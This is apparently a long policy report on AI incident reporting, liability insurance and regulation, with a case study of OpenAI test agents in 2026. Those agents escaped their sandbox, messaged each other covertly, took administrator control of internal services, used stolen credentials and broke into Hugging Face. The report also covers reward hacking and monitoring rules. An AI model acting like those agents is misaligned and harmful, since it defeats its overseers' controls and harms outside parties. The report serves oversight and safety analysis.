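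Lawyers were still giving similar advice in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, republished that January, tells companies to prioritize confidentiality from the start of an investigation. Guidance on JD Supra, a site for legal advice, warns that a company may lose its protection by sharing findings with its insurer.

Insurers could request reports on minor incidents, since few of these end in court. Governments could also protect the reports by law, but this would make it harder for customers to win compensation from a company that was careless with their data.

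### AI exclusions and AI policies

Most insurance policies do not mention AI. If a company's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, its ordinary liability policy may pay, or the company may have to argue in court that it is covered. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a RAND study that divided insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that explicitly cover them and those that say nothing, which were the largest group.

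More insurers are preparing to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They remove general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Insurers had asked for the exclusions, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Other insurers wrote their own. One from W.R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone suing it claimed that AI was involved.

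CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. These figures show how many insurers want the option, which they may not use. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and RAND found no data on how many insurers had adopted Verisk's. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one expert expected insurers to adopt the exclusions rapidly but thought it might not be clear whether they had until policies came up for renewal.

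An exclusion removes moral hazard, because the company has to pay for the loss itself. In the example, the control would again save the company $500,000 a year, so the company would buy it. But this only works if the company knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), says that many companies have lost cover for AI without realizing it. Her company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, so she has an interest in the problem. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, also warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Even a company that knows about the exclusion may not have enough money to compensate the people it harms.

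A few insurers cover AI failures. Munich Re has done so since 2018. It agrees with the customer on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system and pays if the system does worse, so it has a reason to test the system first and something definite to measure afterwards. Armilla covers inaccurate or invented output up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. AXA XL covers some losses of companies that build or run their own generative models, but not those of companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can inspect a model the customer controls much more easily than one that belongs to somebody else.

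Demand for AI insurance is hard to judge. In a 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers said they needed AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. They may not act on those answers, just as few consumers leave companies that have breaches despite saying they will. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that the head of the broker CRC Specialty expects businesses to hold back until they have lost money. The Geneva Association also found more interest among companies that had already had serious AI incidents. This suggests adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy and so make cover more expensive for everyone else.

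In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. There is little sign that insurers changed their terms in response. CSIS says the market reacted by excluding more from coverage, but its main evidence is that Verisk was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Verisk confirmed this on 10 July, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had said anything publicly, so the drafting can't have been a response to the disclosure.

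The incident did show how unclear existing policies are. An analysis with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define a "user". If a user has to be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own.

### Whether insurers could govern AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models can buy only limited insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not pay for all of it. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company has told investors there may be no single insurer able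 to cover such an incident.

Developers also limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard contract caps its liability to a business customer at whatever the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A customer that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000. An insurer can't give a developer much reason to prevent losses that the developer doesn't have to pay for. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's AI policy, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability.

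Supporters of insurance think it could make AI safer, as it did with fire. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that insurers can reward safe developers and penalize reckless ones without waiting for a government to act. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which would profit if this happened. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. CSIS accepts that cyber insurers failed to improve security, and blames a lack of shared incident data, agreed standards and independent checks. It proposes that the US government help create all three for AI.

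Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will ever do this well. They expect AI insurers to copy cyber insurers and set prices by size and industry, because judging an AI system's safety takes expensive expertise and past losses may reveal little about new models. Insurers willing to do that work may still lack access to the models. CSIS cites an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re that found the insurance market has no way to evaluate the most powerful models when developers restrict who can use them.

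Most of the existing loss data is about other problems. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI that RAND examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people). An insurer would learn a lot about copyright and fraud from these cases, but very little about models that break out of a test. The losses also range widely, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion.

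AI failures may also hit many customers at the same time. The insurer at the start of this section could expect about 100 losses a year because its 1,000 customers failed independently. If they all depended on one AI model, and a fault in it hit them all about once a decade, the insurer would pay $9 billion in that year and nothing in the others. Its average annual cost would still be $900 million, but a $9 billion payout could easily bankrupt it. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* compares this danger with terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, they restricted cover until governments agreed to share the risk.

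Even a perfectly priced policy would not give a developer enough reason to guard against the very worst outcomes. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once damages would exhaust a company's assets and insurance, any further harm makes no financial difference to it. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets and insurance has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer and its insurer would bear only $100 million of it. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth it for society but not for them.

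AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI developers carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The US government has backed nuclear insurance since 1957 because private insurers would not accept the whole risk. CSIS objects that the US has only about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while AI models run inside many thousands of businesses. This is a good objection to insuring every user of AI in the same way, but it is weaker for the few companies that build the most powerful models. A bigger problem is that if a government covered these companies' largest losses without charging for the risk or setting safety conditions, it would bring back moral hazard for the failures that matter most.

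## What regulators require and which failures they never see

Insurers often pay a claim without seeing a written account of what went wrong. A regulator can demand one, but only for the failures the law covers. The details of the law also affect whether a company treats a report as a warning or as paperwork.

### How a reporting rule can make failure routine

A reporting rule usually sets a threshold for how serious a failure must be before a company has to report it. If the threshold is high, a company can have a small failure every month without the regulator knowing. If it is low, the regulator may get so many reports that nobody reads them closely.

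A vague reporting threshold lets companies decide what to report. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine safety-critical US industries. In one example, the US road safety regulator had not made clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. The carmakers gave misleading answers and denied that the faults affected safety, but one later recalled its cars for the same faults the regulator had identified.

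Short deadlines mean incidents are reported early, often before the company understands what happened. The EU's AI Act therefore lets a company file an incomplete first report and add details later, which works only if somebody reads the later version. Standard notices make reports easier to compare but also easier to produce. After five breaches, a company may have a template, a law firm and a mailing service ready, so it can handle a sixth without much thought.

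A company can plan for a fine if it knows the maximum. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) lists the penalties for failing to tell people about a breach. The maximum was $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas and $500,000 in Florida, though many states set no maximum. If notices cost $1 each, telling a million Floridians that their data had been lost would have cost $1 million, twice the largest fine for keeping quiet. Unless the company also feared lawsuits or bad publicity, silence would have been cheaper even if the state was certain to find out.

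### Whether breach notices reduce harm

By the end of 2009, 45 US states had breach notification laws. Supporters expected people who received a notice to protect themselves, and companies to improve their security so that they would not have to send one.

Counting breaches before and after a disclosure law takes effect can't show whether the law worked. Companies that used to keep quiet now have to report, so the count goes up even if the true number of breaches falls. Romanosky and colleagues instead used identity thefts that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission, with figures for every state in each half-year from 2002 to 2009. Because states passed their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states with a new law to changes elsewhere, while allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

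Breach notification laws cut identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. Breaches at companies accounted for at most about 35% of the identity thefts with a known cause, so identity theft overall fell by only around 2%. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because a notice can prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

Aniket Kesari of New York University later examined individual provisions of these laws by comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of other states, a method called synthetic control. According to his summary, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, basic notices to consumers had little effect, but requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches increased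 these reports by 4%.

That increase might be a sign of breach fatigue, which Romanosky and colleagues say the legal scholar Fred Cate had warned about earlier. But people who receive more notices may also check their accounts more often, which would increase reports of theft without any increase in theft. Kesari's figures can't separate these two explanations.

He also found that some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and that companies there did not report a breach even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim report that consumer complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

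The weak effect of consumer notices would make sense if companies lose few customers by sending them. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this at Home Depot, a US home improvement chain that lost the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. They compared 20 weeks of debit card sales at 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles and 114 stores that did not. If the breach had driven customers away, sales should have fallen further at the stores near a Lowe's, where customers could easily switch, but the data showed no such difference.

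Hydari and colleagues conclude that notification laws may be ineffective. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a relative fall of up to about 16%. Their estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. But Home Depot's stores took in about $80 billion a year, so even a lasting fall of 2%, too small for the study to detect, would have cost $1.6 billion a year in sales. Home Depot did not mention lost sales when it warned investors about the financial risks of the breach.

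### The SEC's four-day rule

Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to tell investors about any "material" cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Cracking the Code* (2023) explains that they must report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days. The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, according to JD Supra. The SEC requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but a company that decides slowly still has more time to report.

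The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures that 48 companies made in roughly the first ten months of the SEC's rule. IT Brew (2025) reports that the number of disclosed incidents rose by 60% under the rule, but fewer than one in ten disclosures described the material impact. One of the report's lead authors attributed this to companies' fear that the SEC would punish them for failing to disclose. *Cracking the Code* likewise describes disclosure as the safest course when a company is in doubt. Unlike the carmakers, who could report too little because their requirements were vague, these companies responded to vagueness by reporting too much, probably because they saw more risk in staying silent.

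*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, is more favorable to the rule. It shows that companies now disclose breaches much sooner after discovering them. Their first reports are shorter and less specific than before, but follow-up reports are more common. Share prices also respond more strongly to these filings than to other breach disclosures, even after accounting for the severity of the breach, which suggests that investors find the filings useful.

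The filings could also show which companies keep having incidents. In Block's sample, 15 of the 36 companies had filed two or three reports. Block counts each filing as a separate incident, but follow-ups have become common, so some may be updates on an earlier one.

The SEC's rule is designed to inform investors, not to measure harm to anyone else. A breach that costs $50 million takes 5% of the value of a $1 billion company but only 0.025% of the value of a $200 billion one. The larger company may reasonably decide that the breach is immaterial and file nothing, even if the same number of people had their data exposed. The SEC tells companies to consider non-financial effects too, such as damage to their reputation, but from the investor's point of view.

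### Notifications and fines in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a much lower threshold. Since 2018, an organization has had to notify its data protection regulator of a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The organization must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high.

The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day across Europe in its January 2026 survey, up 22% in a year. At about 160,000 a year, there are too many for regulators to investigate each one in depth. The increase could mean more breaches, better detection or more willingness to report. A regulator could learn more from how often the same organization reports a breach.

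Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the limit is €1 billion, which is much harder to treat as a running cost than Arizona's $10,000. But a company will also consider how large the fine is likely to be. DLA Piper put all GDPR fines in 2025 at about €1.2 billion, but that total is little help in estimating the fine for a breach, because the largest fine in it, €530 million against TikTok, was for sending users' data to China rather than for a breach.

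In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organizations to notify regulators of a breach only when the risk to people is high, and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. This would spare organizations and regulators a lot of paperwork, but regulators would no longer see most small breaches, including repeated ones at the same organization. Kesari's results don't clearly support the change, because they suggest both that reporting low-risk breaches can be counterproductive and that notifying a regulator is the most useful part of a notification law. Europeans already receive notices only about high-risk breaches, so the proposal would do little to reduce the public's notification fatigue.

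### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

Organizations that keep having breaches rarely explain why in their notifications. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major incidents and publish what it learned. Its members were government officials and outside experts, and it could not force companies to give evidence.

In 2024 the board reported on an attack in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. Companies' own reviews, by contrast, tend to stop at the particular fault.

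In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating the Chinese attacks on US phone companies, and it never published a report on them. A report might have shown whether T-Mobile had stopped the hackers, as the company claimed.

Companies still had to report cyber incidents to many other parts of the government. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another, at 22 federal agencies. Scattering the reports across agencies makes it harder for anyone to put them together and notice a pattern.

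### Incident rules for AI developers

Few governments require reports about general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had such rules in November 2025. New York and Illinois have since added rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply.

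| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; fines apply to those with annual revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
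| **Reportable incident** | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to a model's stolen or altered weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Closely follows California's definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
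| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who sees the report** | California's Office of Emergency Services; the public gets an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
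| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| **Near miss in a laboratory** | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Possibly, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is similar to the California and New York laws, but from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law with this requirement.

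California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it covers. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than a day. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million. Developers could easily budget for the California fine, though they might still report to avoid the publicity of a state lawsuit.

### Near misses inside a laboratory

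Suppose an unreleased model escapes its sealed test environment and reaches the internet. The developer's staff notice and shut it down within an hour, and nobody is hurt.

Under California's definition, losing control of a model is reportable only if somebody dies or is injured. Catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, is also reportable. An escape that causes neither injury nor catastrophic harm might still be reportable if the model deceived the developer's staff to get around their controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The developer judges this first, and if it decides that the escape is not reportable, the state may never learn about it.

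SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An escape might appear in that summary, but the summary may leave out the individual events behind the assessments.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a broader definition of a safety incident than California's. It covered a model acting without a user's request when this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The version that takes effect in 2027 follows California's narrower wording.

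The European code could cover the escape if the model had broken into someone else's computers or copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside machine. It is less clear how the duty to report applies to an unreleased model. If the model had reached the internet but done nothing there, the developer would probably not have to report it in Europe either.

These gaps matter because most incidents do little or no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents led to major harm, 18% led to minor or temporary harm, and 82% to none. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow a similar pattern, but if they do, a rule that covers only major harm would miss more than 99% of them.

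The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025, including some from frontier AI companies. It notes that dangerous behavior often first appears when companies use new models internally, where external documentation rules don't apply. It recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. Making near-miss reports voluntary would spare regulators thousands of trivial reports, but it depends on companies wanting to report, and the experts thought companies had little reason to.

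### Why companies keep AI incidents private

McGregor thinks companies keep their records of AI incidents private mainly because the records list the harms that a plaintiff would have to prove. He thinks this legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the result. If courts treat software as a product that can be defective, they may treat AI models the same way.

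Companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in their models, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm or an incident. A bug report can help an engineer fix a fault, but it doesn't help an outsider count how often AI systems disobey their instructions.

McGregor bases his account on years of trying to get companies to share incidents, and he doesn't measure how much liability matters compared with bad publicity or competition. Some evidence that liability matters comes from medicine. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

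Fear of regulators has a similar effect. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its failures and punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report voluntarily. The airlines' confidential reporting system avoids this partly by sending reports to an agency that does not regulate airlines. Without this kind of protection, a new reporting law may even lead companies to write less down, as cyber insurance did.

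As with breach reports, protecting AI incident reports from use in lawsuits would make it harder for victims to win compensation. A law could reduce this problem by still letting victims obtain the underlying logs, though companies would then have a reason to keep fewer logs.

McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because companies and governments already have routines for sharing security weaknesses. Collecting evidence that could increase powerful companies' liability is much harder politically. But a system that starts with security incidents could miss many of the most important cases of AI misbehavior, because a model that misbehaves without an attacker may not look like one.

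### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It centers on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

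The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying.

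Some of this applies directly to escapes from a laboratory. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company that monitors for such access should detect more near misses, and an auditor who can see the results could ask how the company responded.

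But none of the commitments with deadlines requires companies to report an incident to the government or the public. An auditor could find that a model had escaped five times in a year and might tell only the company. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so they could later relax them, as NASA relaxed its limits on O-ring damage, without breaking the accord. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

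## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. (An agent is an AI model that can use a computer to carry out a task without step-by-step instructions.) Nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in. But OpenAI's staff had noticed agents going beyond what they were allowed to do three times in the previous seven weeks, and each time the work continued, once after a two-day repair.

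Most of what is publicly known about those decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in late August. Outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them, including CrowdStrike, helped run the response. In other breaches, that arrangement has often meant no written report. OpenAI's report is detailed for a company's account of its own failure, but OpenAI does not name the people who made the decisions and gives few of their reasons. It says it is still reviewing its handling of such incidents separately.

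### Late May: something a team noticed

OpenAI's test environments were meant to keep agents off the internet, except where a task needed limited access. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, which OpenAI had not intended, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

OpenAI does not identify the team or say how it classified what it saw. The behavior apparently did not count as an incident, so nobody had to act on it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's AI incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, says in one place that escalation did not lead to an adequate response and in another that nobody escalated the signals. It matters which is right. If the team told nobody, the company lacked a way to pass on such news. If a manager heard about the behavior and let it continue, that manager accepted it,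 as NASA's managers accepted O-ring damage.

Staff may have seen the behavior as ordinary cheating. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that affects all of today's leading language models, so a model looking online for an answer would not have seemed very strange. But an agent that gets onto the internet can harm people outside the company as well as spoil a test result. On 26 May, agents were already using Hugging Face users' login credentials without permission, though it is unclear whether the team knew. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July break-in.

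### 27 June: part of the test

The next warning came during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Agents in this test are supposed to behave like hackers. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were passing messages and using a shared service to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

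In an ordinary company, a security team that traces suspicious scanning to an authorized test can usually close the case. At OpenAI, the test was authorized, but the agents were supposed to attack only their assigned targets. Staff classified the scanning as part of the test, which explained where it came from but didn't settle whether the agents were allowed to do it.

The on-call staff also did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service a day earlier. The agents kept that control until 4 July. For OpenAI, stopping the run would have meant little more than a delayed test. But it probably would not have prevented the July break-in unless someone had also investigated why the agents were communicating.

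### 4 July: a security fault

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it went down. The next day, responders discovered the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw, and on 6 July they told the software's developer, JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

As a response to a hacked server, this was quick and competent. Closing the hole and revoking the credentials often gets rid of an outside attacker, but this attack came from OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI then restarted. By 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages.

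Repairing the server also did not change the models. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when they could exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the break-in and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had increased sharply during training.

The leaders of incident detection and response did not know at the time that the agents had a message board, or did not grasp its significance. But the team in May had seen messages on it, and the responders in June had identified it. This repair is the clearest case of absorption among the decisions, because OpenAI used an existing routine to fix the damage and left its cause in place.

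### 11 to 20 July: another company's breach

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to the company's analysis, which Lemieux and Abouzeid quote, its security system connected the first signals of an attack but rated the alert too low to page the on-call team. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing which AI model was responsible.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At this stage, OpenAI regarded the breach as a supplier's problem and itself as a possible victim.

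OpenAI discovered its own role through a separate alarm. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach. If the agents had been less conspicuous inside OpenAI, the company might have taken longer to link them to the attack. Hugging Face might still have made that link, because its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server.

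OpenAI told the public on 21 July, although California's reporting law probably did not require it to tell even the state.

### Whether this was normalization of deviance

Knowledge within OpenAI was divided in a way that fits structural secrecy, but the failure was more basic than NASA's. The people overseeing the shuttle knew about the O-ring damage and misjudged how serious it was, whereas OpenAI's response leaders apparently did not know about the message board at all, or did not know enough to ask about it.

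The period before the outage also fits Turner's idea of incubation. Lemieux and Abouzeid count seven weeks from the agents' first message to the outage. NASA's engineers had years to reconsider the O-rings, but the break-in began 14 days after OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue and four days after testing resumed. A safety committee that met monthly could have missed both decisions.

Normalization of deviance is harder to show. Lemieux and Abouzeid call it a hypothesis, because one episode can't show repeated acceptance and the known history of decisions is too short to test it. At NASA, the same group reviewed the damage after each flight and treated the last safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. This episode arguably contained three acceptances, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that the staff on 27 June relied on what happened in May, or that those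 who restarted the tests in July relied on either earlier event. Each group may have been seeing the behavior for the first time.

Internal messages could show whether this was habituation or normalization. A message from 27 June saying that agents did this all the time would suggest habituation. A new rule after May that allowed agents to exchange messages, or a decision to resume testing because the earlier escapes had done no harm, would be evidence of normalization.

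A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had no category for a test that attacks the systems around it. The company comes close to saying this when it writes that such behaviors "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". If so, staff could have followed their usual rules each time without lowering any standard. The remedy would be to define the new kind of incident and put someone in charge of it.

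OpenAI knowingly accepted some of the risk by running the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. It had a good reason to turn off the safeguards that block hacking, because they would have made it impossible to measure how well the models could hack. That reason does not apply to monitoring. OpenAI already used AI to check some models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had concentrated on models its staff used for coding. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the alert on 27 June also reached staff in time, and they decided not to stop the test.

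### What OpenAI stopped, and when it resumed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It took nine days to find every version, even though the emergency occupied the whole company.

The delay to OpenAI's next major model, Astra, had a partly separate cause. In early August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had committed to pausing development if a model reached this level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

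OpenAI has explained the pause in different ways. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the incident, to make its training systems more secure. Both the incident and the Astra finding probably contributed. The Astra finding at least crossed a limit the company had set in advance, while OpenAI has published nothing to suggest it had a similar limit for agents that escape from a test.

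OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in. Another model from the same family was among those that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

| Work | Stopped or delayed | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests, after the outage | About 5 July | 7 July, after the repair |
| ExploitGym | 20 July | No restart date given; by 1 September OpenAI was using its hardest tasks in a simulation |
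| The research model mainly responsible | By 25 July | No restart date given; OpenAI moved the model to restricted storage |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | For two weeks after the incident | By 18 August, with better isolation and more monitoring |
| The largest planned training run of this kind | On hold until late August | 28 August, under new safety and security requirements |
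| Release of Astra | Delay announced on 7 August | 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted |

The new rule for responders may be the most important change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that when the monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe.

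The rule might still not have stopped the test on 27 June. That alert was real, and the responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym, but someone would also have had to recognize that the agents were crossing a critical boundary. OpenAI said in August that it was developing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. It was also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert.

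OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Managers could reduce monitoring to free up that capacity, and several months without an incident would make the reduction look safe.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave it some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when it ran without the usual safeguards. Astra never tried. This is a large improvement, but the result doesn't rule out rare misbehavior. A model with a 3% chance of trying in each test would still have about a 5% chance of making no attempts in 100 independent tests.

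OpenAI continued to delay releases. In late September, it postponed its newest model over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

### Disclosures and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Other developers soon reported similar events. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real companies' systems during security tests, and a later review found a fourth. Meta also reported that models had escaped during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted other companies to check their own records or made it easier for them to admit what they found. Escapes had not necessarily become more common, since nobody had been counting them consistently.

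In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement, but the incident may not have caused it. A letter with so many signatures may have taken longer than a week to organize, and it was about the automation of AI research, a broader concern than escapes from tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

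### The official inquiries

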